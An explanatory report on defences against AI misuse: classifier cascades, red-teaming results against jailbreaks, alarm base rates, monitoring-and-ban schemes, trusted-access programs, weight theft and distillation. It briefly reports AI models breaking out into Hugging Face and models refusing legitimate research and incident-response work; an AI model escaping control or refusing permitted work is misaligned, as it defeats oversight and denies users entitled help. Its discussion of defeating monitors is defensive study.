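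Layers are less likely to miss the same misuse if they work from different information. An output classifier can catch a dangerous answer to a request that looked innocent, and a review of the whole account can catch a series of answers that were each acceptable. But when any layer can block a request on its own, false alarms add up, because an honest user has to get past every layer.

### How classifiers learn what to block

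Most classifiers are trained on thousands of labeled examples. Collecting these takes time, and a policy change usually means retraining the classifier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard avoids retraining by taking a written policy as input each time it classifies a text. This approach suits uses where speed matters less than accuracy.

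Anthropic's researchers also start from a written policy, but they use it to produce training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this policy a constitution. It lists permitted as well as restricted content, because a classifier that learns only what is forbidden tends to block too much. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories include explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted ones include purifying controlled chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category, and software then translates and rephrases them. The researchers add harmless text and fine-tune language models to distinguish permitted from restricted content. When a new threat appears, they can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

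After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold stops more of the harmful answers but also more of the harmless ones.

Having one language model check every word that another writes can take a lot of compute. Providers reduce this with a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes only the doubtful cases to one that needs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, which used a fast first step to discard most of the candidates. The first classifier in a cascade can raise many false alarms without disrupting users, since it decides only what gets checked again. But it must rarely miss misuse, because the second classifier never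 sees what the first lets through.

### How well Anthropic's classifiers held up

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a subject. They reasoned that building a weapon takes many steps, and that a person without expertise would need detailed, reliable help with most of them.

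They tested an early version by red-teaming, which means having people or programs try to defeat a system's safeguards. The company invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When the researchers required roughly the same detail, the best participant got answers to six.

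In one report that had looked like a complete success, the classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after each flag. Testing the classifier by itself would not have revealed this error.

The early version also refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a second version, focused on chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. With these classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that the classifiers had not been trained on, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing by 23.7%. These are good results, but the second version was tested only with automated attacks, not with the thousands of hours of human attacks that the early version faced.

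Anthropic published a successor a year later. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input classifier with one that reads the request and the answer together, since some answers look harmless until one knows the question. They then built a cascade whose first stage is a linear probe. A probe takes the activations that the main model has already computed, a, and calculates a weighted sum,

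z = w · a + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A high z indicates danger. The main model has already done the expensive calculation, so the probe costs almost nothing. In training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not condemn a whole answer.

In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges (a request together with its answer) to a separate classifier. The system then combined the two scores as 0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's. This works partly because the two make different mistakes. Scores from a probe and a classifier were less correlated than scores from two ordinary classifiers, and adding the probe stopped more jailbreaks than adding a second classifier. That gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to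 measure it.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four systems using eight forbidden questions. They counted a flaw as high-risk if it produced detailed answers to more than five of them. The table gives computation as a percentage of what the older classifiers needed, so it excludes the computation used to run the main model.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk flaws found | Share of real traffic refused |
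|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier that passes doubtful cases to a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe that passes doubtful cases to a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because testers found so few flaws. If the last system had been as weak as the one above it, testers would have found 1.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and prizes changed between rounds.

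Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions past either cascade. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. The classifiers therefore seem able to stop an opportunist and delay a skilled team.

### Why nearly every alarm is false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when dangerous exchanges are rare. If 100 of every 100 million exchanges are dangerous, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 95 dangerous exchanges and about 100,000 harmless ones.

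| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous exchanges | 95 | 5 |
| 99,999,900 harmless exchanges | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million |

Of roughly 100,095 alarms, 95 are real, which is less than 0.1%. In general, if b is the share of exchanges that are dangerous (the base rate), s the share of dangerous exchanges that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

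share of alarms that are real = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f).

Catching every dangerous exchange would add only five real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in a million. That is hard to achieve by tuning the classifier, so the provider's response to an alarm has to reflect how weak the evidence is.

Automatic blocking makes sense even at these odds, because it stops 95 dangerous answers and each false alarm denies an honest user one answer. But the false alarms are not spread evenly across users. If a million of the 100 million exchanges concern biology and all the false alarms are among them, biologists will lose one answer in ten, while the average user will never notice the classifier.

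At five minutes each, reviewing all 100,095 alarms would take one person more than 8,300 hours, or over four years of full-time work. Suppose a second classifier checks the alarms first and keeps 95% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. Reviewers would then receive about 1,090 cases, of which 90 are real, and could finish in roughly 90 hours. This works only if the second classifier does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

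Reporting users to the police based on a single alarm would be indefensible, since it would accuse more than 1,000 innocent people for every guilty one. An account's history provides better evidence. Two alarms in ten exchanges would be very unlikely if false alarms were random. But a virologist sets off the same false alarm repeatedly for the same innocent reason, so someone still has to read the conversations before the provider bans or reports anyone.

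### Sending doubtful requests to a weaker model

A provider can pass a request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards redirected queries on some topics, including parts of cybersecurity, to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company set the safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model quickly. According to the company, they sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

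That figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of traffic in the classifier study, because a session can contain many exchanges. A safeguard that wrongly flags 0.1% of exchanges would interrupt nearly 5% of 50-exchange sessions. Long sessions are common in programming, and a low average rate may not matter much to a user who is interrupted halfway through fixing a difficult bug.

A provider that sends flagged requests to a weaker model can tolerate more false alarms, since most people whose ordinary questions are flagged will still get a decent answer. This protects against misuse only as long as the weaker model can't be used to do much harm. That condition becomes harder to meet with each new generation, because the second most capable model is usually last year's best.

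### OpenAI's account of its safeguards

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, released on November 18, 2026, covers models from training to public use. Much of it concerns keeping OpenAI's own models under control after some of them broke into Hugging Face in July. It describes four layers of safeguards: training the model to behave as intended, limiting the files and networks it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring for anything unusual. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarizes the document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

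During research, OpenAI depends mostly on isolation and monitoring. After release, it relies more on the model's training, classifiers, and investigations after the fact. In those investigations, AI agents and people look for users involved in hacking, biological weapons or illicit distillation. They can combine evidence from several accounts, while a classifier that sees one exchange at a time cannot. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that outsiders test the misuse protections of the most capable models, and that OpenAI held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

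OpenAI and Anthropic use much the same design, combining fast automatic checks on each exchange with slower investigation of accounts. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of leading developers' practices, likewise treats monitoring and access control as the two main measures at deployment.

### Who gets blocked by mistake

Both companies admit that their safeguards stop legitimate work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. OpenAI later said that Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Improving both matters because a model can always do better on one by doing worse on the other.

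These figures and statements cover how often safeguards act across all users, not how often they stop a virologist or a security tester. Some signs suggest that the rate is much higher for such people. When Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their classifiers to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. In a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published research, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 declined 12% of the tasks, although all of them came from scientific papers. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model to analyze the July break-in.

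None of this measures how many experts the safeguards wrongly block. A provider could measure it by asking a sample of biologists and security staff to submit their ordinary work, then publishing the share that its safeguards blocked. Until someone does, a low average refusal rate is poor evidence that the people who most need a model for dual-use work can use it.

### Can bans make up for unreliable refusals?

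Greenblatt (2024) argued in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* that a provider could prevent catastrophic misuse by detecting and banning the people who attempt it, even if its models remained easy to jailbreak. He assumed that amateurs trying to build a biological weapon would need to make hundreds or thousands of requests for advice, so the provider would have to detect only one of those requests to catch them.

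Suppose an attacker needs 100 requests and the monitors notice each one with a probability of just 5%. The chance that they notice at least one is

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%.

The essay, which also appeared on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposes a separate biology service to make this work. Users would prove who they are and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Several monitoring models would score each exchange. Some would receive only the request or only the answer, which makes it harder to find an attack that fools them. To save money, the provider might run only a random selection of the monitors on each exchange. Experts would read the most suspicious exchanges, perhaps one in 1,000. The provider would permanently ban anyone they caught attempting a biological attack and refer that person to the FBI. It would also ban users for attempted jailbreaking alone.

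A provider needs to read flagged requests before banning the user who sent them. If monitors wrongly flag one request in 1,000, an honest biologist who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, so automatic bans would soon ban most of the people the service is meant for.

The 99.4% figure assumes that the 100 chances of detection are independent. An attacker who finds one method that defeats the monitors every time will get through all 100 requests unnoticed. Greenblatt acknowledges this and hopes that a varied set of monitors will be hard to defeat consistently, since each failed attempt risks a ban. That hope is reasonable when the attacker is a beginner, but less so when the attacker is a group that can practice on open-weight models first, although Greenblatt would let his test teams practice this way too.

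The number of requests matters just as much. The same monitors would catch only 40% of attackers if ten good answers were enough, and 5% if one were enough. Greenblatt doubts that so few answers would help much with a biological weapon but recognizes that others may disagree. That doubt was easier to defend in 2024, when models answered questions one at a time. An agent can now carry out a long project on a single instruction, but the project involves many separate steps, and the provider can inspect each of them.

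A large number of attackers would also make a failure more likely. If 200 independent groups each had a 0.6% chance of escape, the probability that at least one would succeed is about 70%. Greenblatt proposes watching for this. If more than three FBI investigations were open at once, the provider would have to shut down the service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

Greenblatt expected the provider to have more room for error with hacking. Thousands of people already hacked for a living, so a model would do harm mainly by making their labor cheaper. He estimated that keeping the total below 100,000 criminal requests might be enough to hold the damage under $100 million. That estimate now looks optimistic, because some models can take over a hardened test network in a few hours. The provider also cannot confine hacking skill to a separate service, because the main model needs much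 of the same skill for programming, and checking every customer's identity may be impractical.

The scheme gives no protection against misuse of open-weight models, because their users have no account that a provider could close. Letting customers fine-tune a hosted model also weakens the protection, though to a lesser degree, since they might teach the model something that the monitors do not recognize. Greenblatt suggests limiting fine-tuning of powerful models to large corporate customers. Within those limits, the central idea has held up well, and OpenAI's searches across accounts are a version of it.

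### What monitoring costs in privacy

A provider that reviews accounts has to keep records of what people ask, and some of those people are patients, lawyers or employees discussing company secrets. Hackers could steal these records, and courts could demand them. In the worked example, reviewers who checked every alarm would read about 1,000 innocent conversations for each dangerous one.

The provider can reduce the exposure by removing names before a reviewer reads a conversation, and by using the scrambled identifiers that OpenAI recommends to follow a user without learning the person's email address. Clifford notes that a company can compile reports on broad patterns of misuse without any employee reading individual users' data. The company can use such reports to improve a filter, but not to determine whose account to close.

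Greenblatt argues that users should expect their requests to powerful models not to be private, much as a company expects a contractor to read the emails it sends. That seems fair for a specialized biology service whose customers have agreed to scrutiny. It is much harder to accept for a general chatbot, because people confide in it about their illnesses and marriages.

Some business customers can arrange for the provider to keep none of their data, but this removes the record that a later investigation would need. A security company that passes OpenAI's vetting for stronger hacking tools still needs separate approval for this arrangement, which OpenAI calls Zero Data Retention. The records of customers with the most dangerous tools matter most for preventing misuse, but they may also describe unrepaired security holes in clients' networks.

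### Tracing fakes afterwards

To counter deepfakes and machine-written propaganda, a provider can also mark what its model produces. A watermark is a slight alteration to an image, recording or text that people don't notice but software can detect. A provenance label is a record, attached to a file, of how the file was made, usually with a digital signature that shows whether the record has been changed.

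Watermarks and labels are forms of harm mitigation, because they take effect after the model has produced the content. They can help a news organization check a photograph or a platform label a video. Clifford judged watermarks most promising for images and music and much less effective for text, because it is hard to give a few sentences a hidden mark that survives rewording. Labels are easier to lose, since a screenshot doesn't preserve them. A missing mark doesn't show whether content is AI-generated, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the marking out. Neither tool does much for a person who answers the phone and hears a relative's voice asking for money, as there is no time to check.

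## Who should get capabilities that are too risky for general release?

A safeguard that blocks dangerous requests from everyone also blocks security testers and virologists who have good reasons to make them. Under trusted access, a provider checks who these people are and gives them capabilities it withholds from the public. Anthropic and OpenAI each built a large trusted-access program in 2026, mostly for people who defend computer systems. Defenders have since repaired hundreds of software flaws that the restricted models found. But the programs also let two companies, and to some extent the US government, decide who may use the best defensive tools.

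### Using a model without holding a copy

Trusted access is a form of structured access, in which people use an AI system through a controlled service instead of receiving a copy. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) describes the aim as keeping dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible while preserving access to those that people can use safely. The developer must restrict how people use the system and prevent them from getting around the restrictions by modifying the system or working out how to rebuild it.

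A provider that hosts a model can limit what each customer does with it, for instance by letting one analyze malicious software and capping the number of requests another can send. It can also watch for misuse and withdraw access. A developer that publishes the weights can't keep this control for long, because someone can retrain the model to remove restrictions such as a rule against writing attack code.

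Customers can lose all access to a model suddenly, but they keep any attack code it has already written for them. In June 2026, US export controls cut customers off from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within weeks of their launch. Anthropic announced on June 30 that the controls had ended and that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day.

### A trusted-access program, step by step

OpenAI started its program for defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. It later set out to admit thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The program is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak.

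Suppose a small firm that hospitals hire to test their networks wants to join OpenAI's program. It fills in an application, and OpenAI may ask about its security skills, the defensive work it plans to do, and the account it will use. OpenAI weighs the firm's identity, the risks and the intended use before deciding whether to approve it. Individuals and governments have their own application forms.

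Approved customers get one of two levels of access. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most companies to start with Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work inside their own organization. Daybreak Red, for more advanced work, requires separate approval. A firm that tests clients' security by breaking into their networks would probably need Red. The most capable model, GPT-6 Cyber, has a further requirement.

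The firm must then protect its account. OpenAI checks whether individual applicants have verified their identity and set up hardware security keys, small devices that a thief cannot copy by stealing a password. When OpenAI introduced the rule in May, organizations could instead confirm that their login system resists phishing. These rules protect logins but not an API key that a programmer has left in an app's code.

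OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates how vetting changes the help a user can get, using a request for a working attack on a known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. For a vetted user, GPT-5.5 wrote the attack and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, prepared the live attack and tried it on a local test server.

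The user in this example identified the target only by its web address. An identity check can show who the user is, but not whether the website's owner has agreed to the test. A firm with a genuine contract to test one hospital could attack another. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access for users will require more confidence about "what systems they are targeting" and whether the work is authorized. A provider could ask the owner to post a code on the site, as companies already do to prove they control a web address.

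OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay "within the scope that researchers set", according to its *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This should help prevent an agent from accidentally entering a system that nobody asked it to test. It does less to stop a dishonest user, who can set a scope that includes systems they have no permission to test.

Anthropic also stores what customers send to its Mythos models, and what they get back, for 30 days by default. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the stated purpose is to catch new kinds of attack, new jailbreaks and abuse spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms. Anthropic is preparing a system that runs automated checks on records kept in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, some verified security customers can keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic stores nothing.

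Finally, the provider can revoke access. OpenAI grants access to a particular workspace and API project, so it could switch off the security models there and leave the customer's ordinary service running. That makes it easier to suspend access during an investigation, because a mistaken suspension would disrupt less of the customer's work.

### How the main programs differ

In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use the model to secure important software. Anthropic gave access to the launch partners and more than 40 other organizations. Two months later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members, each of which had to meet security requirements first.

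In June, Anthropic began offering one model as two products: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same model "with the safeguards lifted in some areas." The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that security teams and life scientists apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate programs.

OpenAI trains separate models for its most trusted customers. On November 5, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra adapted for security work. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) attributes the small number of initial customers to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

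| Program | Who can get in | What they get | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (from April 2026) | About 50 organizations at first, then about 150 more | Claude Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 | Security requirements for new members |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Vetted security teams and life scientists | The same model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards | Records kept for 30 days by default |
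| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber (spring 2026) | Verified individuals and organizations | The general model, with fewer refusals of defensive work | Phishing-resistant login for the most permissive models |
| GPT-6 Cyber (November 2026) | Selected Daybreak Red customers, with all of them to follow | A model trained to find, exploit and fix flaws | Approval for Red and a further requirement |

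The two designs differ in what a jailbreak of the public model would expose. Fable 5.2 has all the capabilities of Mythos 5.2, so anyone who found a reliable jailbreak for it could get the restricted abilities without applying for access. OpenAI keeps GPT-6 Cyber's extra skill in separate weights, so a jailbreak of the public model would not expose it. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the public GPT-6 Astra can already take over a hardened test network when its safeguards are off.

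Running one model has advantages too, because the public gets the newest model for everything outside the blocked areas, and Anthropic can widen access by changing permissions instead of training another model. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap is small, but a test this broad provides little evidence about the effect on virology. Anthropic lists only Mythos 5.2's scores for hacking and protein design, so how much the safeguards limit unvetted specialists in those fields is unknown.

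### What defenders have found and fixed

Both companies justify trusted access by saying it helps defenders repair flaws before attackers get equally capable models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window". The programs have clearly helped people find flaws, but the evidence that they have helped people repair them is more mixed.

| Who searched, and with what | What they found | What happened next |
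|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, with Claude Mythos Preview | 271 flaws in the Firefox browser | Mozilla fixed all 271 |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, with Mythos Preview | About 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity | No published count of fixes |
| Anthropic and about 50 partners, with Mythos Preview | More than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May | In open-source projects, 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws by early June |
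| OpenAI, with GPT-6 Cyber | 81 new high-severity flaws in Firefox | Mozilla began releasing fixes soon afterwards |

The Mozilla and Cloudflare figures come from HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, and the count of open-source fixes comes from Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for its model.

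The case for trusted access depends on restricted models finding things that public ones would miss. Mozilla's experience supports this. An earlier scan of Firefox with a public Claude model found less than a tenth as many flaws as the restricted model did, though in a different version of the browser. OpenAI reports a similar jump in attack skill, with GPT-6 Cyber writing working attacks for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same supporting software.

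But finding a flaw doesn't make software safer until someone fixes it, and the flaw may become more dangerous if the report leaks. By early June, maintainers of open-source software had fixed only 6% of the flaws reported to them. Some of the other reports were probably recent, since the project was two months old. Still, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the speed of verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now limits progress, as the speed of finding them once did.

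The security writer Bruce Schneier is more skeptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he rejects the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, suspects that something is wrong with the data, and calls Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, because they would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to flaws that are already fixed, and publishing their details would let outsiders check how serious they were. Mozilla's 271 fixes show that repairs can keep up with discoveries when a well-staffed organization searches its own code. Repairs have kept up much less well where volunteers receive reports from someone else's search.

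None of these counts measures how many attacks were prevented. A repair matters most if an attacker would have found the same flaw, and nobody knows how often that is true.

### Checking who buys computing power

Vetting the users of one company's model does little about people who train or run their own models. But many of them rent the computing power they need. Know-your-customer rules, like those banks follow to prevent money laundering, would require the companies that rent it out to identify their customers.

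Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes checks on buyers of computing on the scale needed for the most advanced models, and on buyers of special access to high-risk model capabilities. The seller would have to establish who is buying, who ultimately controls the access, and whether later activity suggests a stolen account, evasion or serious misuse.

If a newly founded company tried to rent thousands of AI chips through a reseller, the cloud provider would check both the company and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. If the answers raised doubts, the provider could ask more questions or refuse the order. It would also keep monitoring after the sale, for example for a customer who splits a large order among several accounts. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* notes that Microsoft already applies checks in proportion to risk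 on Foundry, its service for AI models. It recommends that larger providers share their tools with smaller ones.

If one provider turns a buyer away, the buyer can try another, perhaps in a country with weaker rules. Microsoft therefore wants governments to agree on common minimum standards for verifying customers and owners, monitoring them, keeping records and sharing information. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) connects the proposal to American concern that Chinese companies can use US cloud providers to rent computing power that export rules prevent them from buying as chips.

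Customer checks matter most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot vet anyone. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that Microsoft would exempt these models from mandatory government testing. Brad Smith, the company's president, has presented customer checks as an extra layer of protection for them. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs many chips to run, so a group wanting to use it on a large scale might well have to rent them.

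The checks would still miss a good deal of misuse. Removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200, which buys far too little computing to reach a threshold set for the largest jobs. A lower threshold would catch more attackers, but it would also subject universities and small companies to questions designed for a bank's riskiest clients. The checks would not cover anyone who already owns enough chips. A cloud provider can easily count the chips a customer rents, but it may have to inspect private data to learn what the customer is doing with them.

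Microsoft sells both cloud computing and access to models, and a large seller can afford compliance more easily than a small one. Sharing its tools would reduce that advantage but not remove it. This commercial motive is a reason to examine the thresholds closely, but the proposal still has merit because computing power is one of the few things a well-hidden attacker may still have to buy from a stranger.

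### Stolen weights and copied answers

All of these controls work only if the provider has the only copy of the model. Anyone who steals the weights, or receives a stolen copy, can use the model like an open-weight one, without applying for access, being monitored or risking a ban, and can also remove its refusals.

The size of a model's weights file offers some protection against theft. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a closed model with 3 trillion parameters, about as many as Kimi K3, would fill 3 terabytes, or 24 trillion bits. A thief could send them out in less than seven hours over a connection that carries a billion bits per second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 million bits per second, the transfer would take about 28 days, giving its security staff much longer to notice. This would not stop an employee who walks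 out with a disk, so developers also need to restrict who can read the file and keep it encrypted.

Someone with ordinary access to a model can also copy it through distillation, by sending it a large number of requests and training another model on the answers. The copy is imperfect, but whoever makes it controls it completely. Shevlane discussed such model stealing in 2022 as a threat to structured access, because a user with a good copy no longer needs the provider's permission.

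Anthropic's September 2026 report describes only one case of misuse involving its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. It was a case of distillation, which means training another model on a model's outputs to copy its capabilities.

Distillation is hard to detect because each request can look legitimate. If 1,000 accounts each send 100 ordinary programming questions a day, they collect 3 million answers in a month, and no single account looks unusual. The provider has to notice that the accounts are connected. Identity checks help because opening 1,000 accounts under verified names is much harder than opening them with disposable email addresses.

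Anthropic also tries to make Fable 5's answers less useful for training a copy of the model. VKTR reports that Fable 5's safeguards send some suspected distillation requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so the copy learns from a weaker model.

Safeguards on the public model limit what a copy trained on its answers can learn directly, because a blocked answer teaches the copy nothing about making a weapon. They are less effective at keeping a copy from learning to hack. Much of that skill comes from ordinary programming, as Kimi K3.1 Pro showed, so a copy trained on Fable's programming answers could gain it too. A vetted user's account would be even more useful for training a copy, because it gives the answers that the public model withholds.

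### Who gets left out

The software developer Andrew O'Shei (2026) thinks restricting GPT-6 Cyber is reasonable, but argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can afford demanding compliance contracts. These companies depend on open-source software whose maintainers can't afford such contracts, and attackers will eventually search that software for vulnerabilities with equally capable tools.

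Providers have offered several remedies. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organizations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply, without guaranteeing them credits. OpenAI also lets security companies build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), so a customer such as a dentist's office can benefit without being vetted. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

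Credits remove an obstacle for volunteer maintainers. At the starting price of Mythos 5.2, a scan that reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million costs $1,200, which is a large expense for a volunteer, though not for a bank. But the low rate of fixes suggests that maintainers lack time even more than access. Paying people to review reports and write patches might protect more users than giving every maintainer a better tool for finding flaws.

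Access is also uneven between countries. The roughly 150 organizations Anthropic added when it expanded Project Glasswing came from just over fifteen countries. After the June export controls, a set of US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 first, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its other partners in the United States and abroad. People in countries without access still benefit from repairs to shared software such as Firefox or Linux, because the update protects everyone who installs it. But those repairs don't protect a national tax system or a regional hospital's records software, which only local defenders are likely to inspect.

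Independent researchers can verify their identity with OpenAI and get some of the benefits, but the most capable tools, GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2, are mainly for approved organizations. Providers can defend favoring organizations because they usually have security staff, a legal identity and something to lose. A university or nonprofit could run an approved account for researchers who have no employer in the field and vouch for the people who use it.

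### Who counts as a defender?

A company that runs a trusted-access program decides which of its customers, critics and competitors may use its best security tools. If it turns down a rival security firm, that firm may never learn whether it was refused because of risk or for business reasons. Shevlane recognized in 2022 that structured access could centralize power in this way.

Releasing a high-risk model to everyone would give it to attackers too, so someone has to decide who gets access. An outside body could make that decision instead of the seller. When Microsoft researchers withheld data on how to evade DNA screening, they gave it to an outside nonprofit that checks each request. AI companies could send disputed applications to a similar body. At a minimum, they could publish their criteria, report how many applicants they reject and why, and let rejected applicants appeal.

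Government involvement would not settle who should get access. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations only after the US government approved it on June 26, and a foreign hospital had no say in that decision. Governments also apply for access themselves, and OpenAI has a separate form for them. They are difficult applicants because the same agency may defend its own country's networks and break into those of other countries. OpenAI limits Daybreak to authorized defensive work, but that rule will be hard to enforce against an agency whose other work is secret.

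### When a vetted user leaks

The more people a program admits, the more likely it is that one of them will abuse their access or lose control of an account. Project Glasswing grew to about 200 organizations. If each independently had a 1% chance of such a failure per year, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 87%.

A program therefore has to be able to withstand a leak, and the damage depends on what gets out. An employee who misuses an account, or a thief who steals one, can use the model only until the provider notices, and some safeguards still apply. For example, GPT-5.5 with trusted access still blocks requests to steal passwords, deploy malicious software or attack other people's systems. The most permissive models have fewer such limits, which is a good reason to give them to fewer people and monitor their use more closely.

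A leaked list of unfixed flaws is worse, because closing an account does not undo the leak. In early June, maintainers of open-source software had about 1,500 reported flaws still to fix. Providers can reduce this danger by telling each maintainer only about the flaws in their own software, and by reporting flaws no faster than people can fix them. But while providers hold reports back, an attacker with a comparable model may find the same flaws.

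## Who is protected, and who loses, when model weights are withheld?

Withholding a model's weights protects the public from attackers who can't get a comparable model elsewhere, mostly opportunists. Organized criminals and states can also steal the weights, distill the model or use a rival's release. Some of them may find a substitute sooner than a small hospital or a volunteer programmer does, so withholding the weights can hold back defenders as well as attackers. For hacking, the wait is now fairly short for both groups, because open-weight models match the best hosted ones after about six months.

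### The case for open weights

Some research is impossible without the weights. To study how a model arrives at an answer, a researcher has to examine the calculations inside it, which a hosted service rarely reveals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions that some of the institute's work on model transparency depends on having the weights. Outsiders can also test an open-weight model without asking its developer for permission, and repeat the test years later on exactly the same model. With more people looking, someone is more likely to find a flaw, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed.

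Open weights also help people keep their data private. A hospital, for example, can run a model on its own computers, so that no patient record reaches an AI company. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, staff needed a model to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The hosted models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, so the records never went to an outside provider. Hugging Face afterwards advised companies to leave the safeguards on hosted models in place and to keep a vetted model of their own ready for work that hosted models reject.

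Nobody can switch off a downloaded model, but a provider can raise the price of a hosted one, retire it or lose the legal right to serve it to a customer, as happened with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

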